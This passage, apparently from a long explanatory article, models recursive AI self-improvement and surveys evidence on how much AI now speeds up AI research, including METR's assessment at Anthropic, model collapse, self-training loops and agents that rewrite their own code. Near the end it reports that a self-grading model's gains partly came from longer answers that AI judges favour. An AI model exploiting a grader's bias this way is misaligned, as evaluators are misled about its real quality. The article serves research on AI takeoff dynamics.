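where g* is the long-run rate. Suppose outside inputs triple every year, λ is 1 and L suddenly goes from zero to 0.9. After two years, growth is five times as fast as at the start and still speeding up. An observer could easily conclude that the loop had begun to sustain itself, but it would slow down again if the outside inputs stopped growing.

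Values of L just below and just above one are also hard to tell apart. If outside inputs are fixed, β is 1 and growth starts at 100 percent a year, then after two years the growth rate falls to 91 percent with an L of 0.95 and rises to 111 percent with an L of 1.05. Measurement uncertainty could hide a difference of that size.

### Software alone

The simplest models of an intelligence explosion keep computing power constant and let AI do all the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Ord explains a step these models rely on in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If a program needs half as much computing power to run, the same computers can run twice as many copies. The number of AI researchers therefore grows in proportion to efficiency, so m × c equals one and the loop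 strength equals the returns to research.

This makes it possible to estimate L from past data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the method, which is to check whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. If two doublings of research inputs brought three doublings of efficiency, r would be 1.5. Eth and Davidson compared progress in AI software with growth in the number of human researchers, and found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that AI could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months on fixed computing power. The returns that Chan and colleagues use apply to a model of the same type.

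Counting only researchers overstates the returns if computing power for experiments grew faster than the workforce, because total effort then grew faster than the headcount. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. The method also assumes that progress has been steady. If efficiency growth was still speeding up or slowing down in response to earlier changes in effort, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth isn't r.

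AI won't take over all the work at once, and in a second 2025 model Davidson and Thomas Houlden let AI's share of research labour rise as it becomes more efficient. If human and AI labour add together, a 1 percent increase in the number of AI researchers raises total labour by 1 percent times AI's share. The loop strength is then r times that share. If r is 1.5, the loop strength reaches the threshold of one when AI supplies two thirds of the labour. Returns measured while people still do most of the work can therefore be above one long before the loop strength is.

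Ord points out that a model of this kind describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because it produces more and more researchers of the same ability. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if the estimated returns are right, and a million copies of a mediocre researcher might not find what one very good researcher would.

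### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at the threshold from a different direction. Suppose AI capability gets slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. Better AI speeds up later research, which tends to widen the lead. But research at a higher level of capability is also harder, which tends to shrink it. Burtsev's reproduction number compares the two effects:

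R = χa/σ.

The recursive gain a is the proportional increase in later research productivity from each unit of extra capability, before any losses. A fraction χ of this gain survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. The hardening rate σ is the proportional fall in research productivity for each unit of extra capability. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1, then R is 1.5 and the lead grows.

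χ can be high without an autonomous AI. A laboratory whose staff quickly check and adopt AI-written improvements can have a higher χ than one whose agents work alone but produce code that fails its tests.

Burtsev independently derived the same threshold as Cunningham and colleagues. His capability measure tracks how far the resources needed for a fixed set of tasks have fallen, on a logarithmic scale, so equal increases represent equal percentage reductions. If we use the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency as this measure, the hardening rate is β and the surviving gain χa is λmc. The ratio of gain to hardening rate is then λmc/β, which equals L.

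More computing power speeds up progress in Burtsev's model without moving the threshold. A laboratory that makes twice as much progress in a year gets twice as much help from its better AI, but research also becomes harder twice as fast. The ratio of the two, R, stays the same, just as L doesn't contain the outside inputs X. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that R exceeds one. Computing power can still move the threshold indirectly, for example if it lets a laboratory test and adopt a larger share of the improvements its AI suggests.

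### Why faster research runs into the delay

Let τ be the loop delay, here the time between an improvement in AI and its effect on research. If a lead grows at a rate s, the part that comes back now reflects the lead as it was τ years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−sτ). Burtsev's equation for s can be written as

s + d = dR × e^(−sτ),

where d is the rate at which the lead would fade without feedback. More research throughput raises d, because AI reaches the harder problems sooner. When d becomes very large, the s on the left hardly matters. What remains is 1 = R × e^(−sτ), which gives

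s = ln(R)/τ.

This is the formula for the public address system's growth rate, with R in place of the loop gain. The table shows how the lead approaches this limit when R is 1.5. All rates are per year.

| Fading rate d | Growth of the lead, no delay | Growth of the lead, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.80 |

With a half-year delay, the rate can't exceed 0.81 per year, so the lead takes at least ten months to double, however much computing power the laboratory adds. To double the lead faster, the laboratory would have to shorten the delay or raise R.

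Ord shows that a delay of fixed length in the feedback loop also rules out a finite-time singularity. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate equal to its own square reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it instead adds its square once per trip round the loop, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and it stays finite after any finite number of trips. Reaching infinity in a finite time would require infinitely many trips, so the trips would have to shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. This happens in Solomonoff's speed explosion, where each trip takes half as long as the last. Trips lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shorten quickly enough, because their total length grows without limit.

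Ord considers it highly unlikely that AI developers could bring the time per trip arbitrarily close to zero, and concludes that growth would by default be faster than exponential but without a singularity. For most practical purposes this differs little from a singularity, because a 3.3-million-fold increase in five trips would change the world as much as the infinity in the simpler equation.

### Burtsev's scenarios

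Burtsev also simulated how a loop might cross the threshold and later fall back below it. He put capability on a scale from 0, its present level, to 1, the limit of today's methods. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad human-level competence, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Research gets harder as capability nears the limit, so R eventually falls below one. Meanwhile, χ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as AI becomes easier to integrate into research. The loop delay is half a year, and only the recursive gain a differs between the scenarios.

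| Scenario | Gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev set the 24 years in the first row to match a survey in which experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour. The 96 years follow from his assumptions about the scale. If he had put ASI at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the first row would show 216 years, and feedback would appear to save even more time.

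Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at the dates. In the second row, R stays well below one, yet feedback brings ASI forward by 22 years. In the third, R barely exceeds one, and only while capability goes from about 0.11 to 0.30, well before AGI. The lead this creates remains after the acceleration ends. R stays above one all the way from AGI to ASI only in the last row, where the transition takes less than six months.

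A new method could raise the limit, which would lower the hardening rate and might push R above one again. Research could then accelerate in several bursts separated by slower periods.

### Laboratories that speed each other up

AI companies copy published methods, hire one another's staff and use some of the same tools, so an improvement at one can return to it through another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also passes on 0.4 of an improvement to the other. If both start with an improvement of 1, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 after one trip round the loop. Together they are above the threshold of 1, although each would be below it alone.

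With more laboratories, Burtsev arranges these numbers in a matrix, with each laboratory's own reproduction number on the diagonal and the transfers between laboratories in the other entries. After repeated trips round the loop, the improvements settle into fixed proportions across the laboratories, and each further trip multiplies them by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The network amplifies improvements if that eigenvalue exceeds one.

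For two equal laboratories, the eigenvalue is each laboratory's own number plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. If each laboratory's own number is 0.7, and one passes on 0.8 while the other passes on 0.2, the eigenvalue is 1.1. If only one laboratory passes anything on, the eigenvalue is 0.7, because nothing comes back to that laboratory. A government that measured each company separately could therefore find every company below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it.

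In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories are each below the threshold but share a great deal. They go from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that share little take 6.1 years, even though they put 25 percent more effort into research. Burtsev chose all the transfers, efforts and delays himself, so the comparison shows only that sharing can outweigh effort.

### When revenue buys more computers

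The same mathematics applies to branches of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which progress in one branch makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

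Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to AI. Their condition for acceleration adds the strengths of three feedback loops. The first is the core loop L. In the second, more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for training computers and data that raise capability further. In the third, revenue buys computing power for research, which improves algorithms. If the strengths are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, they sum to 1.1 and progress accelerates, although no single loop would be enough by itself.

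The second loop could sustain an acceleration even without better algorithms, if more capable AI earned enough money to pay for sufficient further gains in capability. Part of this loop already operates, since AI companies spend revenue on chips. But most of their budgets still come from investors, so for now the loop depends largely on what investors expect. Chip prices would also rise if the whole industry bought more, although a single company can buy more without much affecting them.

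Loops through hardware are slower than software loops because they have to wait for factories, but they may be more likely to sustain an acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a chance of about 50 percent that the software loop is strong enough to do so by itself once AI has automated the research. The chance is about 65 percent for better chip technology and about 80 percent for producing more chips. These figures are judgments based on qualitative arguments. If they are roughly right, the software loop, which could produce an explosion within months, is the least likely of the three to be strong enough.

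In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research leads to a singularity within six years if AI also automates 5 percent of research in the other sectors. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. That condition matters because the bottlenecks are the tasks that are hardest to automate. By Ord's argument, the simulated singularity would in reality be a period of very fast growth, because a loop that includes chip production has a delay that can't shrink to zero.

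### Acceleration in only some abilities

An AI that becomes very good at improving algorithms may not become equally good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability into a narrow kind, which helps with AI research, and a broad kind, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow kind is part of the core loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster with little effect on the wider economy.

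The growth rate of broad capability is the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by an elasticity, the percentage by which broad capability rises for each 1% gain in efficiency. If efficiency begins to grow twice as fast but the elasticity halves, broad capability grows no faster than before. This could happen if better algorithms were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising code, but other abilities needed data that companies didn't have.

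Salvaggio's objection about tasks with checkable answers thus fits into the model as a limit on what an acceleration would achieve outside research. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration first, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slower progress in messier work. It might not stay narrow, since a system searching for better scores could discover a way of learning that works in every field.

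### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also end because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only the second. When the second becomes twice as efficient, the total cost falls by 25 percent. Another doubling brings the total to 62.5 percent of the original, and further improvements to the second process can never bring it below 50 percent.

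The loop strength falls in proportion to the second process's share of the cost, which goes from a half to a third and then to a fifth. If the strength was 2 at the start, it is 1.33 after the first doubling and 0.8 after the second. Progress on the second process then slows too, unless AI also learns to improve the first. Overall efficiency stops accelerating even earlier, because each improvement saves a smaller part of the total.

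A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. A kernel is a small program that does basic calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at half of the chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double its speed, while other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

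They consider such spurts very likely. In the METR note, however, two of them say that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any single reason an acceleration would die down, and that they can't rule out a long, rapid one. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. A company could begin to find out by recording which parts of training its AI systems improve, and whether the gains continue after the easy improvements have been made.

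## How strong is the feedback in AI research now?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The result corresponds to a loop strength L of about 0.56, well below the threshold of 1, though other plausible inputs give values from about 0.1 to above 1. Seven weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That finding makes a strong loop more likely but doesn't show that L exceeds 1.

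### Fifteen percent per point

The calibration measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam quotes Epoch's rule of thumb that a gain of five points corresponds to a rough doubling in the length of the tasks a model can complete in METR's tests.

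Among past models, ten times as much training computation went with about 15 more points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. One point then takes about 15 percent more efficiency. (Formally, capability is e raised to the power of the ECI score, and its elasticity to efficiency, c, is 6.5.)

By one estimate, efficiency triples every year. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research, r, are ln 3/ln 3, or 1. A 15 percent gain in efficiency therefore takes about 15 percent more research effort. The loop can sustain itself if a model that is one point better raises research effort by at least that much.

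Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. The calibration compares this with February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had found no clear gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4/16, or about 9 percent per point, and

L = 1 × 6.5 × ln 4/16 ≈ 0.56.

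With steady outside inputs, a loop of this strength would eventually make algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without it.

### From 0.1 to above 1

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures people's productivity, while the formula needs the gain in total research effort, which includes computing power. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of effort, making every researcher four times as productive raises effort only by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows how these changes affect L if r and c stay the same.

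| Gain in researchers' productivity | Labour's weight in research effort | Extra effort per ECI point | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | all | 9% | 0.56 |
| 2 times | all | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | one third | 3% | 0.19 |
| 2 times | one third | 1.5% | 0.09 |

Other errors could make L too low. The 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the latest point probably added more than the first. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times normal in October, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had really doubled, the loop would have been above the threshold unless the two models were more than 4.5 points apart. The answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR regards them as very weak evidence.

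The estimate of r matters just as much. A newer estimate covers the whole development process, not only the first stage of training, and has efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be 2.1 and L would be 1.2. But effort may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each input.

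Naam argued in September that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put L between 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives about the same range when labour has a weight of one third. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method, based on spending instead of surveys, that also gives about this range. They cite estimates implying that one ECI point makes a given amount of AI labour worth 16 to 35 percent more. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, m is 0.015 to 0.03 and L is 0.1 to 0.2. With the higher estimate, L reaches one when AI researchers take about half the budget.

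The gap between 0.56 and Naam's range can therefore come entirely from how one converts a person's reported gain into research effort, without any disagreement about algorithms. Because that conversion is so uncertain, 0.56 is better read as a worked example than as a measurement.

### Asking researchers and timing them

It isn't clear what Anthropic's staff meant by "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a straightforward reading, that the model is worth as much to Anthropic as having each technical employee do four hours' work in every hour. Someone could also report a fourfold gain because one kind of task takes a quarter of the time. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its survey. An engineer who builds a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours works twelve times as fast, but gains little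 if she would never have spent two hours on it.

Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence either way because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own research on how badly people judge such effects.

That research included a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues ran at METR in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent. The tools included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point of the calibration.

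METR repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025. Programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, but both results were compatible with no effect. Many participants had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. This probably excluded the tasks on which AI helps most and so understated the gain. Holding back tasks also makes such trials harder to run as the tools improve.

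Code output is another possible measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's programs as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's total output. In a simple model where code accounts for a third of that output, eight times as much code doubles it (8^(1/3) = 2), and a larger share gives a larger increase. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI systems can easily write long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

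Timing and code counts don't show whether AI can do research that satisfies other researchers. To test this, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit Salvaggio's objection that AI has improved least where no computer can check the answer.

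Models do better on narrower tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite company reports in which models beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. In another Anthropic test, Mythos Preview chose a better next step than human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

### What the companies count

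Anthropic's automation index, published in September, sorts the company's AI research by the role Claude plays. In August Claude led 26 percent of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. According to Naam, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of tasks but completed none autonomously.

The index measures how widely Anthropic uses Claude, but L also depends on how much that use speeds up research. If Claude leads a task that still takes as long as before, the index rises without any increase in research effort.

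OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

OpenAI's data show that its models still needed help with some actual research tasks, even short ones. Naam reports that, without intervention, they completed 86 percent of the shortest tasks, which take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded unaided 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than on average. In METR's coding tests, Mythos Preview had the same success rate on three-hour tasks. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

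He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. The trend may also be flat because staff choose which tasks to hand over and, as models improve, may choose harder ones of the same length. Success would then stay level even though the models were getting better.

Safety ratings use different tests. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level requires fully automated AI research, and one sign of that is several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. A High rating therefore measures how useful a model is now, not whether the next model will add enough research effort to keep progress accelerating.

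### METR at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company started the assessment process earlier in the year, expecting progress to speed up, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

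METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially valuable and could show other companies how to go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on evidence missing from the published report. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

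Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's result depends on which models it includes. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the data from released models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate.

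Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give a speedup of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate their later growth. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

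METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely makes important contributions on its own.

METR also lists reasons why its overall estimate could be wrong. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look higher. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model can do in practice.

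### Do Anthropic's own reports disagree?

In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI, and its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

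METR's figures are compatible with the September finding. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The company could therefore have doubled its overall pace without AI alone doubling it. METR's estimate also includes models that finished training as late as October.

Anthropic's presentation of its figures is still disputed. METR said that the public August report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis within weeks.

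### Why doubling the pace isn't enough

METR's result is more striking when progress is split between computation and algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that training computation grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. With c at 6.5, computation adds about 10 ECI points a year and better algorithms add about 7. If the total doubles from 17 to 34 points a year while computation keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to add about 24, more than three times as many as before.

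Even so, a one-off improvement in tools could produce a burst like this with L well below one. Suppose a new coding agent immediately triples research effort and then gets no better, while people and computing power go on tripling every year. In the model behind L, with no duplication of work, algorithmic progress at once becomes three times as fast. This faster progress makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so progress slows to 1.3 times its earlier rate after a year and 1.1 times after two. If staff adopt the agent gradually, the growth rate climbs for a while instead of jumping.

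Companies have also been giving their AI researchers much more computing power. Part of the speed-up credited to AI may come from running more copies of it. Those copies are an outside input as long as investors pay for them.

An industry's revenue growth can speed up even if no company's does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold throughout. The total grows faster as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. Two companies with equal revenue, one growing 3.5-fold a year and the other 10-fold, would together grow 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

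To estimate L, researchers need to know how much each new model adds to research effort. A company could randomly give some teams its latest model and others the previous one, then compare how much useful research they complete. The trial would have to count finished research, because faster coding adds little if experiments or decisions hold up the work. It would also have to last long enough for teams to run their experiments. With r at 1 and c at 6.5, a gain of 15 percent per ECI point would put L at the threshold.

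Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If trials cost too much, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Repeated assessments like METR's could also show whether a speed-up is a short burst or a lasting acceleration. If a new tool caused most of the speed-up, growth should slow within a year or two, but if L is above one, growth should keep rising even after researchers subtract the effect of extra people and computing power.

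## What happens when AI systems are improved by their own output?

Researchers can build small loops in which a system's output is used to develop it further, and repeat them under different conditions. They can't rerun a whole AI company this way to find out how much its progress depends on its own AI. None of the loops described below led to runaway improvement. Models that train only on text from earlier models collapse, and models that write and mark their own exercises tend to stop improving after a few rounds. Agents that rewrite their own code or speed up model training have made lasting gains, within limits that people set.

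### Copies of copies

Suppose a model is trained on 100 different sentences and can only repeat them at the frequencies it saw. It produces 100 sentences, each picked independently, to train the next model, which does the same. Each original sentence is picked once on average, so its loop gain is exactly one. But a given sentence has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, chance of never being picked, and then no later model can produce it. About 53 percent of the sentences are gone after two rounds and 84 percent after ten. Eventually all 100 are copies of a single sentence. Rare sentences disappear first, because a sentence with 20 copies has almost no chance of vanishing in one round.

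Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, demonstrated the effect in real models and made the term "model collapse" widely known. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on its predecessor's text. When prompted with a passage about medieval buildings, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

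*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error in real models: too few samples, a model that can't represent the true distribution, and imperfect training. Only the first affects the bag. According to the review, collapse is inevitable if no real data enter the loop.

A little real data changes the outcome. Suppose each sentence in a new bag has a 1 percent chance of coming from the original bag instead of the latest one. In the long run, two sentences drawn at random differ 66 percent of the time, down from 99 percent at the start. If the loop gets no real data, they eventually never differ. Raising the chance to 10 percent makes them differ 94 percent of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise argues that even 1 percent real data makes a qualitative difference. Real models may need much more, though. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and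 Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors kept accumulating in a type of model often used to generate images, even though a tenth of each generation's data was new real data.

### Keeping the old data

Developers usually keep the original data when they add generated text. In the bag example, this means adding each new batch of 100 sentences to the old ones instead of replacing them. Suppose the random error in the first batch has a variance of 1 unit. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds roughly another unit, and the total rises as 1 + 1 + 1 + ... until the variety is gone. If the batches accumulate, the second makes up only half of the pool and adds 1/4 of a unit, the third adds 1/9, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65, so the error levels off.

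Researchers still disagree about whether this prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some studies in which the error reaches a plateau, and others which find that collapse persists in mixed data or that accumulation only delays it. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. After ten accumulated batches, the bag's error is 1.55 units, whereas 1,000 real sentences would have an error of only 0.1. The 900 generated sentences have done little damage but added nothing useful, so the accumulated pool counts as collapsed by this definition even though its error has levelled off.

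People also keep writing new text, so *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds fresh human data in every generation, though human data makes up a shrinking share of the total. It then counts how many generations pass before performance drops below a set level.

### Models that mark their own work

Generated data can be useful if something separates the good examples from the bad. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues let a model do this without any human examples:

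1. They make two copies of a language model, a Challenger and a Solver.
2. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one several times. Training rewards the Challenger most when about half of the answers agree, since such questions are neither trivial nor hopeless.
3. The Challenger then writes a large set of questions. The researchers keep those of medium difficulty and treat the Solver's most common answer as correct.
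4. Training makes the Solver more likely to give those answers, and the next round starts with the improved Solver.

The average score of a four-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics tests rose from 42.6 percent to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 percent after the first, second and third rounds. More than four fifths of the gain came in the first round.

The main weakness is that the Solver's majority vote serves as the answer key, so the loop amplifies whatever the Solver already tends to answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the Solver votes nine times. If each vote has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 73 percent of the time, and training on it helps. At 40 percent, the majority is right only 27 percent of the time, and training makes the Solver worse. As the Challenger's questions became harder, the share of correct answers in the key fell from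 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third.

Models that revise their own text have similar trouble. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that such revision usually stops helping within a few rounds. Models often fail to correct a mistake even when shown where it is, and a faulty self-assessment can reinforce a wrong belief.

Self-training works better where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt. In 100 attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, which a reliable proof-checking program can pick out for the model to train on. If the checker instead passes every correct proof but also 5 percent of the wrong ones, only 17 percent of the proofs that pass are correct. A model that judges its own proofs can easily be this unreliable, and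 then most of the proofs it trains on are wrong.

The loop also reinforces whatever the grader rewards, wanted or not. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to grade its own answers and learn from the grades. Over three versions, its win rate against a stronger model rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 percent, as judged by another AI system. But its average answer grew from about 1,100 to 2,550 characters. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the improvement was probably due to length alone.

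### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, which gives the model tools and organises its work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which agents rewrite this program. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the newer system tests each change instead.

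The system starts with an archive containing one simple agent. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent studies the log of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The useful changes included making the editing tools more precise and choosing the best of several attempts.

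The clearest evidence of feedback comes from a control experiment in which the original agent made all the changes. The gains soon tapered off, whereas scores continued to rise when improved agents made the changes, so better agents were also better at improving agents. But a run took two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer one would have raised scores further.

The loop could not produce a better language model for itself. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. The rewritten program also helped another model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5 percent, while the original agent scored 19 percent.

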